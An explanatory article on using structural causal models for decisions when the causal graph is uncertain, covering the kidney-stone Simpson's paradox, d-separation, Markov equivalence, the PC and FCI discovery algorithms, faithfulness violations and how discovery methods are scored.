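# Deciding with structural causal models when the causal graph is uncertain

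## Why does a structural causal model need a causal graph before it can guide a decision?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations describing how the variables in a system depend on their causes. Researchers in epidemiology, economics, statistics and computer science use these models to predict the effects of an action, such as how many patients would recover if every hospital switched to one treatment, or whether a training programme would raise employment. The idea comes from the path diagrams of the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and the systems of equations that econometricians used in the 1940s. In the late twentieth century, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, separately, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed it into a general method.

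Before an SCM can predict the effect of an action, somebody has to specify which variables cause which, usually by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph may be obvious in a small laboratory experiment, but it often isn't in a hospital, a labour market or an advertising auction. Experts may disagree about it, and sometimes it is unclear what the variables should be. The choice of graph matters because two graphs can fit the same data and lead to opposite decisions.

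### Equations, arrows and interventions

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Let Z stand for a person's education and motivation, X for whether that person enrols, and Y for whether he or she later has a job. An SCM has one equation for each variable:

Z = f₁(U₁),  X = f₂(Z, U₂),  Y = f₃(X, Z, U₃)

Each U is random noise that stands for everything the model leaves out, and each f can be any function. The equations determine the graph. In each equation, an arrow runs from every variable on the right-hand side to the variable on the left, which here gives Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. A graph in which no path of arrows returns to its start is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Yang and Bareinboim give a separate rule for noise in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. If two equations share a noise term or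 have correlated noise terms, a dashed two-headed arrow joins the variables on their left-hand sides to mark an unmeasured common cause.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. On the graph, it deletes every arrow into X. If a government drafts everybody into the programme, motivation no longer affects who enrols, though it still helps people find work. The assumption that the other equations stay unchanged may not hold. Wang and colleagues point to treatments that change a patient's behaviour or how the outcome gets reported.

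Two variables are enough to show why observing X = x differs from setting X = x. In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) drops Z and considers two possible graphs for training (X) and employment (Y). In one, training leads to jobs (X → Y). In the other, job prospects lead to training (Y → X), because people with good prospects seek it out or their employers send them.

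Suppose, as an invented example, that X → Y and a coin toss decides who enrols, so half the population does. Of those who enrol, 80% end up in work, compared with 20% of those who don't. Now suppose instead that Y → X and half the population will have work whether or not they enrol. Of that half, 80% enrol, compared with 20% of the other half. In both cases, 40% of people are trained and employed, 10% are trained and jobless, 10% are untrained and employed, and 40% are neither trained nor employed. The average of Y among people who enrolled, E[Y | X = 1], is therefore 0.8 in both.

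If everyone is enrolled, the effect on employment depends on the direction of the arrow. Under X → Y, the equation for Y contains X, so employment rises to 80% and E[Y | do(X = 1)] is also 0.8. Under Y → X, the intervention replaces only the equation for X, so employment stays at 50%. Conditioning on X = 1 gives no such prediction by itself, because it only selects the people who enrolled and doesn't change anyone's enrolment.

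### The kidney-stone figures

Most real decisions involve at least one more variable. The standard example comes from a 1986 study by Charig and colleagues, which compared ways of removing kidney stones in a group of London hospitals. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reproduces its figures for open surgery (treatment A) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation (treatment B).

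| Patients cured | Z = small | Z = large | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 273 of 350 (78.0%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

B has the higher success rate overall, but A has the higher rate both for small stones and for large ones. This is Simpson's paradox, and the arithmetic is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that an overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and that the weights can differ between treatments. Here, 87 of A's 350 patients had small stones, which are easier to treat, compared with 270 of B's. According to *Confounding*, a page on Léon Bottou's website, doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large.

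Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. A confounder that nobody has measured is called a hidden confounder. The graph is the same as in the training example with three variables (Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y), but Z is now stone size, X is the treatment and Y is the cure.

What would the cure rate be if every patient had A? Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the answer from the altered graph, the one in which do(X = x) has deleted the arrow from Z to X. The mix of stone sizes stays as it was, since a new treatment policy does not change which stones people have. The cure rate for a given treatment and a given stone size also stays as it was, since the equation for Y is untouched. And treatment no longer depends on stone size, so the patients on A have the same mix of stones as the population at large. Put together,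 these facts give the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The adjusted cure rate for treatment x is the average of its cure rates at each stone size, weighted by each size's share of the whole population. The raw cure rate, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. For treatment A, it weights each stone size by its share among the patients who received A.

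Small stones make up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%. For A the formula gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833. For B it gives 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779. A comes out ahead, 83.3% to 77.9%. On cure rates alone, a hospital choosing one of the two for everybody should choose A. (Complications are a separate cost, and the 1986 study itself preferred a third treatment, which breaks up the stones with shockwaves.)

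Computing this sum takes only the table, but choosing z requires the graph. The variables in z are an adjustment set, meaning the variables to control for so that an association equals a causal effect. The direct causes of X always form a valid set if they have all been measured. If some have not, analysts use the backdoor criterion to test other sets. A set passes if it contains nothing that X affects, directly or through other variables, and if it blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association that does not come from the effect of X. In the kidney-stone graph the only one is X ← Z → Y, and controlling for stone size blocks it.

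The data must also include some patients on each treatment at each value of z. If the doctors had never used B on large stones, there would be no cure rate for that group to put in the formula.

### The same numbers with a different Z

In *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) keep these counts but change Z to blood pressure at the end of the study. One treatment helps patients recover by lowering their blood pressure, but it is also somewhat toxic. This is treatment B in the table above. The column for small stones now counts the patients who finish with low blood pressure, 270 of the 350 on B and 87 of the 350 on A.

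Z is now a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome, so the arrow runs from X to Z. Suppose also that nothing confounds the treatment. Then the graph has no arrow into X, do(X = x) deletes no arrows, and the raw rates equal the causal rates. B is the right choice because its rate is 82.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other treatment.

Adjusting for Z would be a mistake here because it would compare patients with equal blood pressure. That discards the main benefit of B and keeps only its toxicity, which lowers recovery by 4 to 7 percentage points at either level of pressure. Even with correct arithmetic, an analyst who adjusted would estimate recovery rates of 83.3% for A and 77.9% for B, choose A, and lose about 46 recoveries per thousand patients. In the stone-size case, an analyst who failed to adjust would lose about 54 per thousand. So neither always adjusting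 nor never adjusting is a safe default.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows that timing does not determine whether to adjust for a variable Z. Adjusting for whatever was fixed before the treatment and ignoring whatever came after gives the right answer for both stone size and blood pressure, but it can fail because Z might be a collider, a variable on a path at which two arrows meet. A collider blocks its path as long as nobody controls for it. Controlling for it opens the path and can create a false association. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but they stop being independent for someone who learns that at least one came up tails, because if the first is heads, the second must be tails.

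An exercise by Pearl and colleagues gives a medical version. The day before treatment starts in a randomised drug trial, a nurse gives lollipops to some patients who look depressed, mostly in the ward that is due to get the drug. The lollipops don't affect anyone's health, but who gets one depends on both ward and depression, and depression is a symptom of conditions that make recovery less likely. Randomisation made ward and depression independent in the trial as a whole, but they are dependent among patients with lollipops and among those without. Patients given the drug recover more often overall but less often within each group. This time the overall figure is the right one to use, even though the lollipops came before the drug.

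The kidney-stone counts could have come from a graph with a confounder, a mediator or a collider. Pearl notes that these competing graphs can all generate the same distributions, so we can't tell which is right from the table, even with more data.

Full reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the chance of one at 3% or less in randomly generated tables, but notes that the practical value of this figure depends on the sampling assumptions, since researchers can split real data along many dimensions. Even without a reversal, a bad adjustment set can do harm by making an action look worthwhile when it isn't.

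### What the graph adds to the data

A graph adds assumptions, mostly through the arrows it leaves out. An arrow from X to Y only allows for a direct effect, which might be tiny or zero. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger assumption because, as Wang and colleagues put it, this amounts to asserting that there is no direct effect. Likewise, a dashed arrow only allows for a hidden confounder, and leaving it out assumes there is none.

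In the stone-size reading, the result for A depends on the graph omitting any common cause of treatment and cure other than stone size. *Confounding* raises an obvious candidate, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could easily have affected both the choice of operation and how well it went. If that variable is added to the graph, with arrows to X and Y, stone size alone is no longer a valid adjustment set, and the true ranking might be A over B or B over A. The blood-pressure reading depends instead on the graph omitting every arrow into X, which means that patients came to their treatments as if at random. A randomised trial justifies that assumption by design, but analysts using observational data have to argue for it.

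Some of these assumptions are so safe that people don't notice making them. Pearl and colleagues also give a version of the example in which Z is the patient's gender, and the case for adjusting then depends on the premise that a drug does not change a patient's sex. But no one can test this premise from the table, or even write it down in the ordinary notation of conditional probabilities.

Yang and Bareinboim summarize the general principle with a phrase from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". They rank questions in three layers: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened to particular individuals had things gone differently. There is a theorem that answering a question at one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one. Observational data belong to the lowest layer and decisions to the next one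 up, so no amount of observational data is enough on its own to guide a decision. The causal graph supplies the missing knowledge, at least when its arrows allow the effect to be computed from the data.

A fully specified SCM would answer every question in all three layers of the causal hierarchy, but people rarely know the functions and the noise in that much detail. The graph records only which variables appear in which equation. Together with data, this is often enough to estimate the average effect of a policy. The adjustment formula, for example, doesn't use the shape of f₃.

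A causal graph is not enough to answer questions about individuals. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Both possibilities fit the graph X → Y and give a 50% recovery rate with or without treatment, so even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them. Yet a patient who took the treatment and died would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second. To determine which is true, an analyst needs the model's equations to work out which noise values are compatible with what happened to this patient, change the action, and solve again. Wang and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such answers are typically stronger and often untestable. They are needed to establish whether the treatment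 caused a particular death, but not to choose a treatment policy for a population.

### When a system applies the graph

A surgeon who relies on the wrong comparison can still notice that the next patient is unusual. An automated system applies one graph to a great many cases, often with nobody rechecking it, so it repeats the same error each time. Random mistakes tend to average out over a million decisions, but a wrong adjustment set leads to 46 or 54 fewer recoveries per thousand patients for as long as the system runs.

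Bottou and colleagues met this problem in the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. The engineers were considering a change to the model that predicts clicks, so that its estimate for the second advertisement would take account of how attractive the top one was. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the top one had a high predicted click rate and 6.2% when it had a low one. The relation reversed in both groups when the engineers split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate. Where that rate was low, users clicked on the second advertisement 4.8% of the time below a top advertisement with a high predicted click rate and 5.1% below one with a low rate. Where it was high, the corresponding figures were 15.6% and 18.1%.

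Their preferred explanation was a confounder, the user's intention. People searching for something to buy click more on every advertisement. They cautioned that this explanation assumes there are no other causal paths, and that unknown confounders might reverse it again. Even if it is right, better prediction does not guarantee a better decision. The new model would predict clicks more accurately but would probably still lose clicks and money, because its lower estimates would push second advertisements out of the main column and into the less attractive sidebar.

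Many automated systems have no written graph but still rely on causal assumptions, as Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*. For example, a rule that treats patients whose predicted risk is above some threshold relies on assumptions, usually unstated, about how past treatment shaped the records and what treatment will do now. They argue that where safety, health or legal outcomes are at stake, causal assumptions that no one can verify should count as a red flag against deployment.

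A decision-maker faces graph uncertainty when they know that several graphs remain possible, and graph misspecification when they trust a single graph that is wrong. Automation makes it easy to slide from uncertainty into misspecification. In an example of Kaptein's, a causal discovery algorithm (a program that infers a graph from data) assigns 60% confidence to "training leads to jobs". He says conventional practice is to carry on as if training definitely led to jobs. The other 40% is lost when somebody saves a single graph for the rest of the software to use.

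A hospital that is unsure whether its Z is more like stone size or more like blood pressure knows that the choice between A and B is still open, so it can weigh the two graphs against each other or investigate which is right. If it wrongly assumes that Z is like stone size, it will compare 83.3% with 77.9%, and data from more patients will shrink the error bars around those figures without correcting the mistake.

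## How much of the graph can observational data settle?

A hospital with enough records can estimate the cure rate for every combination of treatment and stone size as precisely as it likes, but those rates are consistent with several graphs. Other patterns in the records may help narrow down the graph. Causal discovery algorithms mostly look for independences, which are pairs of variables that have no association or whose association disappears once an analyst controls for other variables.

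Even with unlimited data, these clues usually leave more than one graph possible. With a realistic sample, an algorithm can also misread the clues and return a wrong graph that looks sound.

### From the graph to the independences

D-separation is the rule for working out which independences a graph implies. It starts from the three ways a path between X and Y can pass through a third variable Z.

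In a chain, X → Z → Y, X might be a course that teaches a skill, Z, which leads to a job, Y. X and Y are associated, but among people with the same skill, those who took the course are no more likely to get a job than those who didn't, so controlling for Z blocks the path. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause, such as stone size, and controlling for it also blocks the path. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, as in the lollipop example, the path is already blocked, and controlling for Z or an effect of Z opens it.

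A path is blocked if any step along it is blocked. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if controlling for it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set, as long as each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes (the causal Markov condition).

Inferring a graph from independences requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that cancel out. Without it, an analyst who found training and employment unrelated could not conclude that training has no effect on employment, because training might help people by one route and hurt them equally by another.

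### Graphs with the same independences

The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are dependent but become independent given Z. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that no set of independence tests can distinguish the three. They form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. The collider X → Z ← Y implies that X and Y are independent but become dependent given Z, so it is the only member of its class.

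Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider X → Z ← Y is unshielded if X and Y are not adjacent. If they are adjacent, they stay dependent whatever the analyst controls for, so no independence between them can reveal the collider.

The two readings of the kidney-stone table pass this test. The stone-size graph has Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The blood-pressure graph has X → Z in place of Z → X. In both, an arrow joins every pair, so neither has an unshielded collider and neither implies any independence at all. The probability of any cell in the table can follow either graph:

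P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

For cured patients on treatment A in the first column, the stone-size graph gives 357/700 × 87/357 × 81/87 and the blood-pressure graph gives 350/700 × 87/350 × 81/87. Both equal 81/700, the observed share. The same holds for every other cell and for any other table, because both products follow from the chain rule of probability.

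Three variables are few enough to count every case.

| Pairs joined by an arrow | DAGs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

Perfect observational data would single out only four of the 25 three-variable DAGs: the graph with no arrows and the three graphs that consist of a single collider. Four variables allow 543 DAGs in 185 classes, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs. Ambiguity is greatest for dense graphs. If an arrow joins every pair among ten variables, the data are compatible with all 3.6 million causal orderings of the variables.

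### Hidden confounders

These counts assume that the data include every common cause. If they don't, an association between X and Y may come from X → Y, from Y → X, from a hidden confounder, or from a combination of these. An algorithm that ignores hidden confounders will draw an edge between X and Y, which means that one causes the other, even when neither does.

The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden confounders. It returns a partial ancestral graph, whose lines have a mark at each end. On a line between X and Y, an arrowhead at Y means that Y does not cause X, and a plain tail at X means that X causes Y, directly or through other variables. A circle means that the independences do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. Arrowheads at both ends mean that neither variable causes the other, so a hidden confounder must link them. Given unlimited data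 from either version of the kidney-stone example, FCI would return three lines with circles at all six ends, and so would determine none of the directions.

Observational data can settle more when some pairs of variables are independent. Suppose a gene and smoking are independent of each other, both cause lung damage, and lung damage causes breathlessness. The gene and smoking are then each independent of breathlessness given lung damage. Under faithfulness, FCI outputs from this pattern that lung damage causes breathlessness, even though it allows for unmeasured confounders. If breathlessness caused lung damage, or a hidden factor caused them both, lung damage would be a collider between the gene and breathlessness, and controlling for it would make the gene and breathlessness dependent.

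This seems to conflict with the rule that Yang and Bareinboim take from the causal hierarchy theorem, that observational data alone is not enough to answer questions about interventions. The theorem means that for every SCM there is another that generates exactly the same observational data but implies a different result for some intervention.

In an invented example, two hidden traits each occur independently in half of all patients. Doctors treat the patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with the first trait always recover, those with only the second recover only if treated, and those with neither never recover. In the records, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated. But the patients who would benefit from treatment never get it, so treating everybody would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. In a second model, one coin toss decides treatment and another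 decides recovery. This model produces the same records, but treatment has no effect.

Faithfulness rules out the first model because treatment affects recovery in that model, yet the two are not associated. The conclusion about lung damage also depends on assuming faithfulness, which is the causal knowledge that the theorem requires. Analysts cannot confirm this assumption from the records because the two models match on every record.

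### Assumptions that break ties

Independences are only part of the information in a dataset. Methods that also use the shape of the distributions can often distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class.

One group of methods assumes that effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, meaning that it doesn't follow the bell curve. Suppose X and N are separate coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1, and Y = X + N. Subtracting the effect of X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X. In the backward model, where Y causes X, the best line for predicting X is Y/2. Its errors are zero when Y is 0 or 2 but plus or minus a half when Y is 1. Because the size of the error depends on Y, the backward model fails and the arrow must run from X to Y. If X and N were Gaussian, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data could not show which way the arrow runs.

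Nonlinear relationships can also make it possible to tell which way an edge points. If Y is a nonlinear function of X plus independent noise, usually no model of the same form fits from Y to X, even when the noise is Gaussian. Averin and colleagues mention one method that uses this, RESIT, which finds directions by testing whether regression errors are independent of the predictors.

Analysts can partly check these assumptions. They can see whether the errors look Gaussian, and if the errors depend on the supposed cause in both directions, something in the model is wrong. But if the errors are independent of the supposed cause only in the X → Y direction, that does not prove X → Y. The test rejects Y → X with additive noise, but the data could still come from Y → X with another kind of noise, or from a hidden confounder. Any joint distribution of two variables can come from an SCM with the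 arrow pointing either way if the noise can interact with the cause instead of simply adding to it.

A third assumption, for linear models, is that all the noise terms have the same variance. If X has variance 1 and Y = 0.8·X + noise of variance 1, then Y has variance 1.64, and the variable with the smaller variance comes first in the causal order. This assumption is the hardest of the three to defend with data because, with Gaussian noise, the backward model fits equally well. It has noise variances of 1.64 and 0.61 instead of 1 and 1, and only knowledge of the system can justify preferring the equal pair. The inferred order also depends on the units, since recording Y in units twice as large cuts its variance to 0.41 and makes Y look like the cause. Equal variances are most plausible when all the variables are the same kind of quantity on the same scale, such as temperatures at several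 points in a machine.

None of this is much help with the kidney-stone table, where all three variables are categories.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

With a finite sample, an algorithm must estimate the independences before it can use them. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden confounders. It works as follows on the lung-damage example.

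1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected line. Four variables give six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence and delete the line if the test finds no dependence. Then repeat while controlling for one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. For each deleted line, record the variables that made the pair independent, the separating set. The line between gene and smoking goes first, with an empty separating set. The lines from gene and smoking to breathlessness go once the algorithm controls for lung damage.
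3. Find each unshielded triple, meaning two variables that both have a line to a third but not to each other. If the middle variable is missing from the pair's separating set, make it a collider. This gives gene → lung damage ← smoking.
4. Direct any remaining line if the other direction would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle. An arrow from breathlessness to lung damage would create a collider with the gene, so the arrow must run from lung damage to breathlessness.

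The output has an arrow where an edge points the same way in every DAG in the equivalence class, and a plain line where its direction varies. FCI starts the same way but needs further tests, because with hidden confounders the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either member of the pair.

Step 2 is the weak point. PC deletes the line between two variables when a test finds no significant dependence, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that they are unrelated. Testing at the 5% level limits how often PC sees a dependence that isn't there, but not how often it misses a real one. Averin and colleagues point out that a false dependence adds a spurious line, while a missed dependence removes a true line and can also corrupt the separating sets that step 3 uses to direct other lines. Power falls as the algorithm controls for more variables, and a stricter significance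 level lowers it further, which leads to more wrong deletions.

PC would go badly wrong on the kidney-stone data. Among the 700 patients, the overall difference in cure rates (78.0% against 82.6%) gives a chi-squared statistic of 2.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. PC would therefore delete the line between treatment and cure, with an empty separating set. It would keep the lines joining stone size to treatment and to cure, because both associations are strong. Stone size would then be the middle of an unshielded triple and absent from the separating set, so PC would make it a collider, which wrongly implies that treatment and cure affect stone size.

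### Two routes that nearly cancel

A surgeon would spot that mistake at once. Others are harder to see. Take three variables with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1:

X₁ = noise,  X₂ = 0.8·X₁ + noise,  X₃ = −0.35·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + noise

The direct effect of X₁ on X₃ is −0.35, and its effect through X₂ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. They sum to 0.05, and since X₃ has a variance of about 1.25, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is only about 0.045. A test at the 5% level needs roughly 3,900 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 1,000 observations, it fails to detect the correlation about 70% of the time.

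If the test misses the correlation between X₁ and X₃, PC deletes the line between them and records an empty separating set. X₂ keeps its lines to both, because those correlations are large (0.62 and 0.38). The algorithm then makes X₂ a collider and returns X₁ → X₂ ← X₃. So one missed correlation removes a true arrow and reverses another. Someone who wanted to raise X₃ would conclude from this graph that changing X₂ would not help, when each unit increase in X₂ raises X₃ by 0.5.

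About 110 observations would be enough to detect the direct effect of X₁ on X₃, because controlling for X₂ leaves a correlation of −0.26 between them. But PC never tests for this correlation, because it has already deleted the line between X₁ and X₃.

Regulated systems can violate faithfulness because their coefficients are set so that routes cancel. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a coincidence with probability zero, assumes that the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. Let X₁ be how cold it is outside, X₂ the output of a boiler with an outdoor sensor, and X₃ the temperature indoors. Cold weather cools the house directly and warms it through the boiler. If an engineer set the boiler's response to 0.7 instead of 0.8, the two routes would cancel (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), and no amount of data would show a correlation between X₁ and X₃. Bodies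 regulate their temperature and blood sugar in a similar way, and central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation. The better the regulation works, the weaker the association between the disturbance and the outcome, and the more likely PC is to delete the arrow between them.

### Why no sample size is safe

For any particular coefficients that don't cancel exactly, a large enough sample will reveal the correlation. But the sample size needed grows without limit as the coefficients get closer to cancelling. With the effect of X₂ on X₃ held at 0.5, the same test would need about 98,000 observations if the direct effect were −0.39 instead of −0.35, and nearly 10 million if it were −0.399.

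A method is pointwise consistent if its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the truth is. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps that probability low for every truth the assumptions allow. PC is pointwise consistent under faithfulness, but a user would need uniform consistency to say that a given dataset is large enough.

In 2003 James Robins and three colleagues published a proof that the second guarantee is unavailable. Zhang and Spirtes (2003) restate the result in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. If the time order of the variables is unknown, or hidden confounders may exist, then under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions no test of a nonzero causal effect is uniformly consistent, except tests that never give an answer. The proof uses the fact that any distribution in which an effect has one value is arbitrarily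 close to another in which the effect has a different value. The heating example is such a case, because its data are almost the same as data from a system in which X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ is the true graph and X₂ has no effect on X₃.

Zhang and Spirtes recover the guarantee by assuming strong faithfulness, whichரequires every correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero to exceed some fixed threshold λ in magnitude, even after controlling for other variables. Standard algorithms are then uniformly consistent. Zhang and Spirtes also consider a weaker assumption, that a small correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, but the algorithm must then sometimes return "no conclusion".

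In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) estimated how often strong faithfulness fails by generating 10,000 random DAGs for each setting, with linear effects drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly 100% of models violated strong faithfulness for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% probability takes around 78,000 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million.

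A model counts as failing if it has even one violation, and ten variables have 11,520 correlations to consider, counting every possible set of controls. PC runs only some of those tests, and a missed dependence may affect only a small part of the graph, so these shares do not mean that PC gets 90% of graphs completely wrong. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only correlations between variables joined by an arrow, with control sets no larger than PC would need, the share fell only slightly.

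The results also depend on how strong real effects are. Excluding weak effects from the simulations helped in sparse graphs. It helped most in trees, where effects can't cancel because only one route joins any two variables. It made almost no difference in dense graphs, where strong effects can cancel too. Results would be worse than the simulations suggest in a system where most effects are weak.

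Knowing the time order removes much of the difficulty. Uhler and colleagues note that an analyst who knows the order is X₁, X₂, X₃ only has to test whether each arrow's coefficient is zero, and faithfulness no longer matters. In the heating example, this means regressing indoor temperature on outdoor cold and boiler output together, which needs about 110 observations instead of 3,900.

### Independence tests need assumptions too

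In linear systems with Gaussian noise, testing for independence only requires estimating a correlation. Without those restrictions the problem is much harder. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if Z is continuous, no generally valid test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has any power. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it will also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random, at any sample size.

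The reason is roughly that no two observations share the same value of a continuous Z. Any remaining association between X and Y might arise because both follow some extremely jagged function of Z, which a finite sample cannot rule out. The problem disappears if Z has only a few values, like small and large stones, because the analyst can test X and Y separately within each group. It also doesn't arise when testing whether X and Y are independent without conditioning on Z, because shuffling one of the variables shows what chance alone would produce.

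So anyone who tests whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z must assume something about how X and Y depend on Z. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption easier to judge. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, using any regression method, and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The main requirement for a valid test is that the regressions are accurate enough for the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. A statistician can usually judge whether that is reasonable for a given dataset. However, the test cannot detect dependences in which the errors are related but uncorrelated.

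### Catching and limiting PC's errors

Since PC cannot avoid mistakes, researchers have recently tried to make them visible. Sometimes the algorithm finds reasons to point the same line in both directions, which is a warning of a mistake. Software often resolves such conflicts without telling the user, for instance by letting the later direction overwrite the earlier one. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, propose reporting a coherency score, the share of the algorithm's independence tests that agree with the graph it returns. Computing the score requires no extra tests or knowledge of the true graph.

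In one example, X affects Y both directly and through a chain of two other variables, and the two effects cancel exactly. PC returns a graph in which X and Y are connected, although its own test found them independent. No conflict appears, but the score is below 1. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs, lower scores tended to go with graphs further from the truth. The score can also help distinguish sampling error from violated assumptions. If the assumptions hold, it approaches 1 as the sample grows, but some violations, such as certain patterns of hidden confounding, keep it below 1 however large the sample.

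A perfect score is weaker evidence. Faltenbacher and colleagues proved that some wrong graphs agree with every test the algorithm ran, and that nobody can detect these errors from the tests and the graph alone. In the heating example, PC misses a correlation and runs five tests in total. The wrong graph, X₁ → X₂ ← X₃, agrees with all five, so its score would be 1. It even agrees with the test that PC skipped, since a collider at X₂ also implies that X₁ and X₃ are dependent given X₂.

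In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) instead try to limit how many false connections the algorithm reports. One of their examples has the same structure as a house with two rooms on the same boiler, where outdoor cold has no net effect on either room, so PC deletes the lines from outdoor cold to both rooms. The two room temperatures are independent only when the analyst controls for both outdoor cold and boiler output. But PC controls only for current neighbours, and outdoor cold is no longer a neighbour of either room, so PC never tries that pair of controls and keeps a false line between the rooms.

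Their version, m-conservative PC, first links every pair of variables that stay dependent given all the others. It then tests each linked pair with every control set within m steps of either variable in that network, even after finding an independence. Where the results conflict, it marks the directions as ambiguous. In the two-room house, it drops the false line and leaves the directions around the boiler open. No method could settle those directions from these data alone, because a different graph could have produced the same distribution.

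The method guarantees that, on average, the share of false discoveries among the reported connections is at most (Δ + 1)·α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the true graph, α is the significance level and p is the probability that the first step misses a link. With three neighbours and both α and p at 0.01, the limit is 5%. The proof assumes a linear Gaussian system without hidden confounders, but only a very weak form of faithfulness. In 1,000 random ten-variable models, violations of ordinary faithfulness were common, but violations of the weak form were rare at m = 2. On simulated data from three cancellation examples, the method's false discoveries stayed close to zero, while PC and two other standard algorithms made errors.

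Under the guarantee's definition, however, a connection is a false discovery only if it implies a dependence that the true graph doesn't. If the output leaves several DAGs open, only the most accurate one is scored. In the one-room house, the true graph joins every pair and so allows every possible dependence. X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ therefore contains no false discoveries, even though it reverses the effect of the boiler on the room. The guarantee limits invented connections but does not ensure that the arrows a decision-maker relies on point the right way.

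Caution also makes the output less informative. On measurements from a physical test rig with 11 variables, the method left the direction of many edges ambiguous. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous triples. Jahn and colleagues recommend using the result to guide which experiments to run next.

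## How well do discovery algorithms do on real systems?

Researchers score a discovery algorithm by comparing its graph with the true one, but people mostly want to use these algorithms on systems whose true graph they don't know. Most tests therefore use simulated data, for which the researchers chose the graph. A few use machines with known wiring, expert-drawn graphs, or experimental results.

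Algorithms that do well in simulation have often done much worse on real data. This is partly because finite samples can make an algorithm such as PC delete true arrows, and partly because some of the simulations made the task too easy.

### Counting wrong arrows

The two most common scores compare the algorithm's graph with the true one arrow by arrow. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows, so lower is better. F1 combines precision, the share of reported arrows that are true, with recall, the share of true arrows that the algorithm reports. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 for a graph with no correct arrows.

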